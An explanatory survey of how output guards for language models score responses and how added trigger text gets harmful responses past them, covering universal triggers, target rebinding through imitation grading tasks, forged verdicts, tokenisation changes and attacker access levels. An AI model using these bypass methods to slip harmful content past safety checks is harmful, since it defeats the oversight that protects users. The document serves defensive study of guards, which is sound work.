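# Trigger-based attacks on the output guards of language models, and the defences against them

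## What is an output guard, and how does it reach a verdict?

An output guard is a model or classifier that checks a language model's response before a person sees it or a program acts on it. Safety training makes most language models refuse many harmful requests, but people find prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around this training, so developers add a separate check. The application delivers the response if the guard clears it. Otherwise, it withholds the response and usually shows a stock refusal instead.

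Guards miss some harmful texts and flag some harmless ones. An attacker can also add words to a harmful text, leaving every harmful sentence in place, and get a verdict of "safe" from a guard that flagged the original. The added text is called a trigger. Whether it works depends heavily on how the guard turns a text into a verdict, which varies between guards.

### Checking outputs and checking prompts

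An output guard checks a language model's response, whereas an input guard checks the user's prompt before the model receives it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, treats a guard as a function that returns "allow" or "block" for a piece of content. Under this definition, a jailbreak beats an output guard only if the guard allows the response and the response is harmful, so allowing a harmless answer to an alarming question is not an error.

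Prompts and responses therefore call for different policies. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's guard of that name, treats classifying prompts and classifying responses as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. Google's policy for prompts, described in *ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma Team, 2024), forbids requests for harmful content, including innocent-looking requests designed to manipulate the model. Its policy for responses forbids the harmful content itself, with the user's message serving only as context.

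An output check has a clear advantage over a prompt check because the disguise on a request often does not carry over to the answer. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) gives examples of prompts, written by an automated attack, that Llama Guard cleared but whose answers it flagged. In one of them, a request presented as historical research produced a poem in the voice of a Nazi official. Other attacks in the same collection passed both checks.

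Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured the trade-off in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. They sent a small language model 720 prompts that benchmarks label harmful and 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Without a guard, the model answered 527 of the 720 and refused 3 of the 250. Adding a prompt check cut the number of harmful-labelled prompts answered to 17 but raised the number of harmless prompts refused to 27. A mixed scheme blocked the worst-scoring prompts, passed the best-scoring ones and checked the responses to the rest. It let through answers to 40 harmful-labelled prompts and refused 10 harmless ones.

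In the mixed scheme, the response check ran 79 times and blocked 13 responses. One of the paper's authors read all 13 and judged seven harmful and six harmless. That is low precision, but the scheme used the check only on uncertain cases, and the guard saw each response without its prompt. A reply such as "yes, twice that amount" means little on its own. The count of 40 also overstates the failures, because it includes every answer to a prompt labelled harmful, regardless of what the answer contained. For example, the prompt "Where can I find people to shoot?" scored 0.78 for harmfulness, but its answer scored 0.01.

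### The main designs

The simplest guard is a general-purpose language model given a short prompt that contains a response and asks whether it is harmful. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as guards of this kind, on 50 harmful and 50 benign responses from each model. Both guards caught at least 96% of the harmful responses. Llama 2 also flagged 42% of its own benign responses when the question came before the text, and 9% when the question came after. It flagged 80% and 38% of GPT-3.5's benign responses in the same two layouts. The sample is small and the models are long out of date, but the result is an early sign that the layout of a guard's input can matter as much as the text under review.

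Llama Guard replaced the general model with one fine-tuned for moderation. Inan and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The guard's input contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any violated categories. ShieldGemma works similarly, but answers "Yes" or "No" for each type of harm.

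*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) introduces Qwen3Guard, a guard with a third label, "controversial", for texts that are safe under some reasonable policies and unsafe under others. An application can count that label as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). A streaming version of the guard scores a response token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) as the language model writes it. Most guards score only the complete response, and by then an application that displays text as it arrives may already have shown the harmful part.

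Other guards take the policy as an input. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard with 3 billion parameters whose input consists of an instruction on how strict to be, a yes-or-no question about the content, and the content. A developer can change what the guard forbids by rewriting the question, with no retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is larger and reasons in writing about a developer's policy before it answers. Its policy sits in the system message, which the text under review cannot enter (Kanwat, 2026, *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*).

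A typed decision model takes a text, a question and a list of allowed answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The best known is Jev, which the company TypeSafe released on 15 September 2026 and which Cognetti and Krishnamachari used as their guard. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed 28 papers from the first days after the release and found clear gains in speed and cost, but no evidence that reading out an answer this way is more accurate than reading the probabilities of label words from an ordinary language model. TypeSafe describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM" but has not published its architecture, so outsiders cannot say how closely it resembles the other designs.

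An embedding-based classifier uses an encoder, a network that turns text into numbers, to map the whole text to one vector. A small classifier then maps the vector to a score. This classifier learns the policy from labelled examples instead of being given a question and a written policy, so a developer who wants a different policy has to retrain it. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that encoder-based classifiers have accuracy comparable to that of small LLM-based guards, with a fraction of the delay.

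*PGuard* (November 2026) compares its system with the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard. A later version of a guard does not always replace or outperform an earlier one. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) concerns image moderation and does not replace the text models of 2024. In the Qwen Team's own tests on English responses, Llama Guard 4 averaged 67.5 on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, while the older Llama Guard 3 averaged 70.7. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged 83.7, but that figure uses whichever of its two modes did better on each dataset, which is not possible in a real deployment.

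### From text to score

An LLM-based guard reaches its verdict in one step of prediction. After the guard has processed its input, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The score uses only two of them:

**score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))**

Suppose "unsafe" has probability 0.72, "safe" has 0.08, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.20. The score is then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90.

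The same information can take the form of a logit margin, the log-odds of "unsafe" against "safe":

**margin = ln( P(unsafe) / P(safe) ) = z(unsafe) − z(safe)**

Here z is a logit, the raw number the model computes for a token before converting all the logits to probabilities. The conversion divides every token's value by the same total, which cancels in the ratio and leaves only the difference between the two logits. In the example, the margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. The score is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)).

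The guard flags a text if its score is at least a threshold τ, or equivalently if its margin is at least ln(τ / (1 − τ)). This margin boundary is 0 for τ = 0.5 and about −2.2 for a more cautious τ = 0.1. The margin is often more useful to track than the score. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 look nearly identical, but their margins are 4.6 and 6.9, so at τ = 0.5 an attacker has to lower the second margin by about 50% more to avoid a flag.

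The designs vary this formula slightly. Shieldstral uses "yes" and "no" as its two words, with a threshold of 0.5. ShieldGemma adds a temperature, which stretches or shrinks the margin, and a constant that pulls the score towards 0.5. In its evaluation, the ShieldGemma Team set both to have no effect and took the highest score over all types of harm as the overall score. For Qwen3Guard in strict mode, Kanwat added the probabilities of "unsafe" and "controversial". He treated gpt-oss-safeguard as a guard that returns only a verdict, so its score is either 1 or 0.

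For an embedding-based classifier, let e be the vector that the encoder produces for the text. In the simplest case the score is

**score = σ(w·e + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))**

Training sets the weights w and the offset b. The product w·e multiplies each number in the vector e by its weight and adds up the results. The value w·e + b then serves as the margin, with the same threshold rule. The e in the definition of σ is the usual mathematical constant, not this vector.

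Both kinds of guard end with a weighted sum. In a standard language model, each logit is a weighted sum over the model's last internal vector, so the logit margin is one too. The main difference is in how the guards compute their vectors. An LLM-based guard computes its vector from the policy, the question and the text together, so the text can interfere with the task as well as with the evidence. An encoder takes only the text as input, so added words can only move the text's vector.

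### What the rates measure

Take a guard that checks 1,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful:

| | Guard flags | Guard clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that the guard fails to flag, which here is 40 / 200, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, which is 40 / 800, or 5%. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of that doubled figure and the total number of errors. This gives 320 / (320 + 40 + 40), or 80 out of 100.

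Harmful responses are rare in most applications, so even a 5% false-positive rate can make most of a guard's flags wrong. If only 1 response in 100 were harmful, a guard with the same two error rates would produce 80 correct flags and 495 false ones over 10,000 responses, so about six flags in seven would be wrong.

AUROC is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Calculating it normally requires the full scores, but the table is enough for a guard that returns only a verdict. Such a guard ranks the harmful text higher when it flags that text and not the harmless one, which happens in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of pairs. It gives both texts the same verdict in another 23%. AUROC is therefore 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875, compared with 0.5 for chance.

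AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a guard may rank texts very well and still have a badly placed threshold. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard had the best average on a related measure of ranking, but its F1 on two sets of prompts was lower than that of a guard that ranked less well. Moving the threshold can change F1 considerably, as Qwen3Guard's two modes show. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the Qwen Team reports an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. On Aegis, another set, strict mode scores higher, with 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode.

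The bypass rate is the share of harmful texts flagged without an attack that the guard clears under attack. Here the guard flags 160 of the 200 harmful texts without an attack. If a trigger gets 120 of those 160 cleared, the bypass rate is 120 / 160, or 75%. If the 40 texts that the guard had already missed stay cleared, 160 of the 200 harmful texts now get through, and the miss rate rises from 20% to 80%.

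A bypass rate thus means little without the miss rate beside it. Kanwat measured five guards with no attack, each at a threshold of 0.5, on harmful and harmless texts from public datasets:

| Guard | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 37.7% | 15.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 72.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10.7% | 27.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.5% | 12.0% |

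ShieldGemma 2B flagged only 168 of 600 harmful texts, so any bypass rate for it covers only those 168. The other 432 got past it without a trigger. Qwen3Guard caught far more harmful texts but also raised more false alarms. The guards would probably do better in everyday use than these figures suggest, since Kanwat chose many of the harmless texts because guards tend to flag them, and three of the five guards are among the smallest in their families.

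### What the attacker controls

In the basic threat model, the attacker can influence only the text under review. Kanwat specifies that the attacker cannot change the guard's weights, its policy, the surrounding prompt or the threshold. The text may be a user's message, a passage the application has retrieved, or the result of an AI agent's tool call. With an output guard, the influence is usually indirect. The attacker writes a prompt, or plants words in a document that the language model will read, and the model must then include the trigger in its response for it to reach the guard.

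Attackers also differ in what they can see. *SoK*, a second survey (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Gray-box access adds limited signals such as probabilities, and white-box access includes the model's parameters. Meta, Google and the Qwen Team have published the weights of their guards, so an attacker can study a private copy with full access even if the deployed guard returns only a verdict.

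A disguise changes the harmful content, whereas a trigger leaves it intact. Hong and colleagues catalogue disguises such as ciphers, translation and the replacement of sensitive words with synonyms or code words. A guard may miss the content because it doesn't recognise the new form. Kanwat excludes such attacks, and requires that the harmful request remain present and readable in what the application passes on. Deleting the trigger restores the original text word for word, and the guard then flags it. Decoding or translating the text before the check may help against a disguise, but it does nothing against a trigger, because the harmful words are already readable.

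## Why can a few added words change an LLM-based guard's verdict?

An LLM-based guard's verdict depends on one number, the logit margin, and every word in the guard's input can change that number. A trigger only has to push the margin below the boundary to change the verdict.

A universal trigger works on many texts instead of just one, so an attacker who finds it can reuse it without searching again. The term comes from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), which attached the same few words to any input of a language system to cause a chosen prediction. Those systems were much simpler than today's guards. But words that work on any input reveal general patterns in how a model makes predictions, and the paper also used its triggers to study these. It found, for example, that question-answering models relied heavily on the words next to an answer.

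### A trigger as a shift in the margin

Let m(x) be the guard's margin on a text x, and let t be the boundary at or above which it flags a text. Let r be a harmful text, d the trigger, and d ⊕ r the two together, in whatever arrangement the attacker uses. A universal trigger is a text d for which

**P( m(d ⊕ r) < t | m(r) ≥ t ) > 1/2**

when r is a random text from some collection of harmful texts. In words, the guard clears most of the harmful texts that it would otherwise flag. The left-hand side is the bypass rate. "Most" is a low bar, and a stricter definition could require 90%. The choice of collection matters as well, since a trigger that works on one-line requests may fail on long answers.

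The effect of the trigger on a single text is the drop in its margin:

**Δ(d, r) = m(r) − m(d ⊕ r)**

The guard clears a flagged text when the added words lower its margin by more than m(r) − t, the distance between the original margin m(r) and the boundary t.

In an invented example, a guard's margins on harmful texts follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5. Its score threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to a margin of 0, and a trigger lowers every margin by exactly 4. The margin of an average harmful text falls from 3 to −1, and its score falls from 0.95 to 0.27. Without the trigger, the guard misses the 2.3% of harmful texts with margins below 0. With the trigger, it misses the 74.8% whose original margins were below 4. The trigger therefore gets an additional 72.5% of harmful texts past the guard. Dividing this by the 97.7% that the guard originally flagged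 gives a bypass rate of about 74%.

The same trigger does much worse against a more cautious guard. With a threshold of 0.1, the boundary moves to about −2.2 and the bypass rate falls to 21%, though the guard also raises more false alarms. A universal trigger works best when the drop it causes is consistent as well as large. If the drop still averages 4 but varies between texts with a standard deviation of 2, independently of the original margin, the miss rate under attack is 66% instead of 75%.

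None of this explains why the margin drops. The guard may rely on features unrelated to harm, in which case particular words or styles should matter. Another possibility is that harmless text around the content shifts the verdict towards "safe", in which case almost any harmless text should have some effect. Or the guard may grade the wrong passage. Its verdict should then depend on how harmful that passage is, and harmless text that doesn't change which passage the guard grades should have little effect. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same guard.

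### Features unrelated to harm

A guard learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless, but the labels don't indicate which differences between the texts matter. Language models often apologise when they refuse a request, so apologies are common in safe responses. The guard can reduce its errors in training by treating an apology as a sign of safety. An attacker can then get a harmful response past the guard by adding an apology to it.

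Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether an added apology changes the verdicts of 11 general-purpose language models acting as safety judges. They paired each response with an otherwise identical copy that opened with a fixed apology, and asked which was safer or whether they were tied. The right answer was always a tie. Nine judges preferred the apologetic copy, by margins (wins minus losses) that ranged from 39 percentage points to nearly 100 for GPT-4 Turbo. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and Command R preferred the copy without the apology by 49 points.

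The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared responses from two different models and an apology changed a model's win rate by at most 15 points. A simple account based on learned associations also doesn't predict the effects of other additions. Safe responses often cite sources, but adding a fake source either made little difference or made judges rate the response as less safe. A friendly closing offer of help, another common feature of refusals, had little effect on most judges. The judges were models from 2024 choosing between pairs of texts, so guards may share this weakness, but the results don't show that every guard does.

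Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four models built specifically to judge safety. They used 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, changed them in several ways, and measured the miss rate each time:

| Judge | Unchanged | Retold as a story | With a request to call it safe | With a long harmless answer added | With harmless text on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
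| HarmBench judge | 12% | 36% | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 50% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 6% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 2% | 100% | 100% |

Retelling a response as a story changes the harmful text itself, so it isn't a trigger. It still tests whether a guard responds to features other than harm, because a human annotator gave the retold responses the same labels as the originals. For three of the four judges, the share of harmful responses missed was 10 to 24 percentage points higher in story form. The fourth, Llama Guard 3, missed one fewer harmful response but flagged more harmless ones. There were only 50 harmful responses, so each one counts for 2 percentage points and the small differences in the table mean little.

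*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) looked for such features inside Llama 3.1 8B. It broke the model's internal activations down into more interpretable features and used those to train a classifier of malicious prompts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts tied to particular datasets and not general signs of malice, although the share ranges from 14% to 56% depending on how strictly one defines a shortcut. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. If some datasets contain mostly harmful prompts and others mostly harmless ones, a classifier can therefore do well in tests partly by recognising a prompt's source.

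*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) argues that a guard must handle ordinary rephrasing before it can withstand deliberate attacks. That seems right, but the style effects in the table are far smaller than the effect of adding harmless text to WildGuard's input. There is good evidence that these models generally rely on irrelevant features, but this weakness alone probably doesn't account for the most effective triggers without at least part of the other two explanations.

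### Harmless surroundings

WildGuard, the best of the four judges on unchanged responses, missed 1 of the 50 harmful ones, but it missed all 50 when harmless text surrounded them. It also stopped flagging harmless responses, 12% of which it had wrongly flagged before. The added text seems to have lowered the margin in favour of a "harmful" verdict for all responses. Harmless text does not always make guards more lenient, however. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 90% with harmless text on both sides but fell to 28% with a single long harmless answer.

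Surrounding text can change a guard's verdict even when nobody is attacking. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application retrieves documents and adds them to a user's query. They tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on 6,795 harmful queries and 54,179 responses, adding five passages from Wikipedia to each query. The passages reversed an average of 10.9% of the verdicts on queries. They also changed 8.4% of the verdicts on responses, even though the responses stayed the same and the passages were added only to the accompanying queries.

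Of the reversed verdicts on harmful queries, 72% were new errors, compared with 33% on 1,569 harmless queries. Both results are consistent with harmless text biasing the guards towards "safe", which would make them miss real harm but also raise fewer false alarms. She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate informative prose with safe content, or may default to "safe" when a more complicated input leaves them uncertain. Their evidence for this bias is weaker for responses. They labelled 50 reversed verdicts on responses to harmless queries by hand, and 62% were new errors.

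The amount of added text had little effect in these tests. One document caused most of the reversals, and using up to ten caused few more. Random documents often caused slightly fewer reversals than relevant ones, but not for every guard. By contrast, Eiras and colleagues found that the HarmBench judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 94% as they lengthened the harmless text. The two studies used different guards, and in the tests on responses, She and colleagues added documents to the query, whereas Eiras and colleagues added text to the response itself. An effect of length on one guard may therefore not appear on another.

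There is also evidence that guards can be too resistant to context. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 general-purpose and safety-specific judges new information or a new definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they were unlikely to change their evaluations when the context or the definition conflicted with what they already treated as safe. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any text added to the input sways the verdict. One possible explanation is that stating a reason to change the verdict often fails, even though text that changes the overall character of the input often works. This would fit the finding that asking the four judges to call a response safe hardly affected any of them.

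*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar resistance to orders, but not to every kind of statement. It compared Jev, five general-purpose models, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small classifier for detecting hidden instructions. In input moderation, telling a judge to ignore its question got past none of the systems tested. In phishing detection, adding one statement made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the emails it had flagged. The same statement had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2, which flagged more hidden instructions.

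The effect depended on the task as well as the guard. False claims that an earlier check had approved the content got nothing past Jev in input moderation, but in phishing detection they led it to clear 19% to 29% of the emails it had flagged. Li and colleagues point out that moderation involves checking whether a text matches a listed hazard, whereas judging an email means weighing the sender, the links and the tone together. Added text may change the verdict more easily when a task has no clear rule.

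### Grading the wrong passage

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* frames safety classification as an instruction-following task for its main guard. Like other LLM-based guards, this guard has to distinguish the task in its input from the material under review. Target rebinding is an error in that step that makes the guard judge the wrong passage, though it may judge that passage correctly.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) states the underlying problem formally. A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token, and a token gets the same vector wherever it occurs. The word "answer" therefore starts out identical in a developer's instruction and in an attacker's text. The proof shows only that these starting vectors don't separate instructions from data, which is less than the title suggests. Later layers also use a token's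 position and neighbours, so a model could still learn to keep the two apart.

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples to test whether models learn the distinction. In each example, the system message gave a task, and the user message could be read either as material for that task or as a separate instruction. The model learned to treat the user message as material. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, its answers hardly changed, because it had learned to choose which instruction to follow by the type of task rather than by which message contained it.

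Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced the problem, but the researchers then found another shortcut. The model gave special authority to the text closest to the beginning of the input. A few harmless general sentences before the real task cut its accuracy on one test from 100% to below 50%. Changing the tokens' position numbers, but not the words, also made the model follow the task less reliably. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers on models' internal activations and found that models represent who wrote a passage by how it sounds, not by its tag.

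Unlike those two studies, Kanwat tested a guard, Shieldstral, using 75 harmful requests that it had scored above 0.9. He fixed the protocol and recorded his predictions before the main run. He extended each request with text that imitated a grading task and supplied a harmless passage to grade. Shieldstral then cleared all 75, and the highest score was 0.469, below the threshold of 0.5. The median score fell from 0.986 to 0.016, or from about 4.3 to −4.1 in margins. That drop of about 8.4 is more than twice the shift in the invented example.

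Two comparisons make persuasion an unlikely cause. Neither a plain instruction to disregard the harmful request nor neutral filler of similar length got the guard to clear any of the 75 requests. With a sample of 75, the true rate for either could still be as high as about 5%, but that is far below 100%.

If Shieldstral was grading the added passage, its verdict should depend on how harmful that passage was. Kanwat tested this with 150 flagged requests and 40 passages that, on their own, scored from 0 to 1. With passages that scored below 0.1, 98% of the requests got past the guard, and with passages that scored above 0.9, none did. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between a passage's own score and its bypass rate was −0.84, where −1 would mean that the bypass rate fell with every increase in score.

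Part of that correlation would appear even without rebinding. A guard that assessed the whole input would also flag one containing two harmful passages, so the failures with harmful passages don't distinguish the explanations. The results with harmless passages are stronger evidence. A harmless passage inside an imitation task got nearly every request past the guard, while neutral filler of similar length got none past it in the main run.

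### How far the evidence for target rebinding goes

Even on Shieldstral, the original request must still contribute to the score after a passage is added. With a borderline passage that scored 0.03 on its own, only 33% of 39 requests got through, and the median score was 0.71. If the guard had graded only the added passage, the score would have been close to 0.03. The correlation of −0.84 has a 95% interval from −0.93 to −0.67, so it only partly supports Kanwat's advance prediction of −0.8 or lower. On a separate set of development data, the correlation was −0.78.

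The comparison with neutral filler depends on which filler is used. In a later test on 50 flagged requests, Kanwat added harmless user prompts with no imitation task. His first choice for each request, made before he had any scores, cleared 28% of the requests. These requests needed an original score of only 0.5 to count as flagged, so some were probably easier to clear than those in the main test. Still, the result means that harmless surrounding text has some effect on Shieldstral, and that the zero in the main run doesn't apply to harmless text in general.

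The explanation fits other guards to different degrees. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard behaves much like Shieldstral. In a test on 30 requests, an imitation task with a harmless passage cleared 93%, and the same task with a harmful passage cleared none. Qwen3Guard also kept flagging texts when the added passage was harmful. On Llama Guard 3 1B, harmless text with no imitation task cleared 41.2% of flagged texts, compared with 4.3% on Shieldstral, so the surrounding text alone accounts for much of the effect on Llama Guard. On ShieldGemma 2B, it made almost no difference whether the added passage was harmful. One kind of imitation task cleared 84.3% of its flagged texts with a harmful passage and 83.3% with a harmless one. If ShieldGemma were grading the added passage, it would have flagged the harmful version, so something else must be lowering its margin.

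All of this evidence comes from inputs and verdicts. Kanwat also looked for the mechanism inside Shieldstral with activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the result. He took 100 attacked inputs and reran each with the harmful request and the harmless passage swapped. From layer 20 of 26 onwards, copying activations at the last position flipped at least 99% of the verdicts, but this shows only that the guard produces its answer from that position. Copying activations at the labels of the imitation task flipped at most 3%.

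The second result is not strong evidence for or against target rebinding. The labels contained the same words in both runs, and Kanwat didn't copy activations at the request or the passage, where the runs differed. He calls the experiment uninformative. A more useful version would replace the activations at the request and the passage separately and check which replacement changes the verdict.

The study is also a single-author preprint, from October 2026, and its main run covers one guard and short English texts. Independent work supports parts of it. Eiras and colleagues and Li and colleagues also found that plain requests and orders have little effect on most guards. The experiments on role separation make it plausible that a guard could mistake material for part of its task, although the models in those experiments favoured the start of the input, and Kanwat proposes a different rule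 for guards. None of these studies varied the harm in a second passage to see whether a guard's verdict changed with it. Kanwat has released his code and benchmark, so other researchers can repeat that test on larger guards and longer texts.

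## Which kinds of attack have been shown, and what does each require?

Published attacks on guards have used five weaknesses: target rebinding, sensitivity to universal triggers, trust in forged verdicts, dependence on how words break into tokens, and sensitivity to text that an attacker has fitted to one item. These categories overlap, since text fitted to one item can also cause target rebinding. Attacks also differ in what the attacker needs to know about the guard, from its full weights to nothing.

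### The five weaknesses

Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of universal triggers against output guards in *PRP*. They paired guards with several language models, some without safety training, and sent each pair 100 harmful prompts. One of these models, Mistral 7B, answered 99% of the prompts when it had no guard. When Llama Guard checked its answers, harmful answers got through for 48% of the prompts without a trigger and for 91% to 93% with one. These models are all out of date now, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. *EchoGram*, by Schulz and Yeung (2025) for the security company HiddenLayer, reports a broader attack, which changes the verdicts of both LLM-based guards and text classifiers and can also flood a system with false alarms.

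Kanwat provides the best measurements of confusion about which text to grade, having tested five guards against 52 families of attack, each a group of attacks with the same structure. For every guard, at least one family got it to pass 93% or more of the texts it had previously flagged. The number of families that worked varied much more between guards. On Llama Guard 3, 44 of the 52 got over half of the flagged texts passed, compared with 8 on Qwen3Guard, so a rough imitation of the grading task usually fools Llama Guard 3 but usually fails on Qwen3Guard. Not all of these results reflect target rebinding, since ShieldGemma's verdicts hardly depended on the passage it was supposed to grade.

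A guard can also produce harmful content instead of a verdict. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on prompts and found two that sometimes did this.

A forged verdict is added text claiming that the content has already passed a check. Four kinds of forged verdict got only 6% to 19% of 200 flagged texts past Shieldstral, while an imitation task got 96% past it. *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025), also from HiddenLayer, reports bypassing the LLM-based checks in OpenAI's Guardrails framework, an attack that Kanwat classes as a forged verdict. Such claims may work better on models that aren't specifically trained for moderation. Eiras and colleagues found that even a plain request to call the content safe worked on one general-purpose judge with 8 billion parameters but had almost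 no effect on the four safety judges they tested.

Changes to characters or tokenisation leave words readable to a person but make the guard split them into different tokens. *Emoji Attack* (Wei, Liu and Erichson, 2024) found that such changes reduced the share of 402 short offensive phrases flagged by four open guards by an average of 12%. It reports a similar reduction when a language model wrote the altered text in its answers. That second test used emojis, which have meanings of their own, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation. Changes of this kind also work on some embedding-based classifiers. They count as triggers only if a reader can still follow the harmful text.

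An attacker with one particular text in mind can search for an addition that works on that text alone. In Kanwat's tests on 50 texts that Shieldstral had flagged, a search that used the guard's scores got all 50 past it. When the search could add only harmless text, with no imitation task, it still succeeded on 35 (70%). Its first choices succeeded on only 28%, so much of its success came from being able to choose among additions.

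### What the attacker needs to know

Mangaokar and colleagues tested the same attack with different levels of access to the guard, which makes their results useful even though the models are old. In one test, Llama 2 70B checked the answers of Mistral 7B. Without a trigger, harmful answers got through for 8% of prompts. With a trigger, this rose to 98% for an attacker who had the guard's weights, 89% for one who saw only its scores, and 66% for one with no access. An attacker with no access develops the trigger on other models and relies on it also working on the guard.

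Having the guard's weights did not consistently help the attacker. When Vicuna 33B was the guard, the attacker with access to its scores succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 89% for the attacker with its weights. Mangaokar and colleagues conclude that the weights added little. Keeping a guard private did not prevent the attack. Attackers with no access to the guard raised the success rate from 13% to 80% when GPT-3.5 was the guard and from 4% to 59% when Gemini Pro was.

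In Kanwat's benchmark of the five guards, the attackers saw no scores but needed to know the format of the guard's input, which is public for guards with published weights. In a small test on Shieldstral, an attacker who had to guess the guard's hidden question still got every flagged request past the guard.

Kanwat's headline figures still depend on some access to verdicts, because he picked the strongest of the 52 families for each guard after seeing the results. A real attacker could do the same by testing a private copy of the guard. The one attack per guard that Kanwat chose before the final tests gives a better estimate for an attacker who can't experiment. These attacks cleared between 71.7% and 100% of flagged texts, depending on the guard.

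Most deployed systems partly reveal the guard's verdict, because the user can see whether they received an answer or a stock refusal. This signal is noisy when the language model's own refusals are worded similarly, because the user can't tell which one refused. By contrast, the harmless text that made WildGuard miss every harmful response was fixed in advance and required no access at all.

### Getting the trigger into the answer

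A trigger can reach an output guard only if the language model writes it. Eiras and colleagues describe two ways to make this happen. The attacker can fine-tune a model to write the trigger, or write a prompt that makes an ordinary model include it in its answer. Mangaokar and colleagues had demonstrated the second method the year before Eiras and colleagues described it as unstudied.

The attack then succeeds only if the model complies with the harmful request, the trigger appears in the answer, and the guard clears the result:

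**P(success) = P(model complies) × P(trigger appears | model complies) × P(guard clears | both)**

Suppose the model complies 80% of the time, the trigger appears in 70% of those answers, and the guard clears 90% of the harmful answers that contain it. The attack succeeds 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 50.4% of the time, even though the trigger works on the guard 90% of the time. A defender can reduce any of the three probabilities:

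| Change | Model complies | Trigger appears | Guard clears | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 50.4% |
| The model refuses more often | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 12.6% |
| The trigger rarely reaches the guard intact | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7.2% |
| The guard resists the trigger | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.2% |

The third row, which looks best, leaves out the harmful answers that reach the guard without a working trigger. If the guard misses 10% of those, they add 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 7.2%, which doubles the total to 14.4%. Removing triggers can't make a system safer than it would be without an attack.

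Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 7.2% per attempt would become about 53% over ten. Attempts usually aren't independent, because a prompt that fails once will often fail again, but limiting them still makes the attack harder.

*PRP* reports that the combined attack rarely worked when the model itself kept refusing. One set of jailbreak prompts got no harmful answers from Llama 2 70B even without a guard, and the combined attack using those prompts succeeded at most 2% of the time. With more persuasive prompts, the same model answered 66% of the time without a guard, and the combined attack succeeded 74% to 76% of the time.

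The second and third steps can also conflict. Mangaokar and colleagues found that longer triggers fooled the guard more often but that the language model reproduced them less reliably. A trigger that works very well when a researcher pastes it into the guard's input may therefore work much less well in a complete system. Further checks add to the steps an attack must complete, although an attack called STACK targets systems with several layers.

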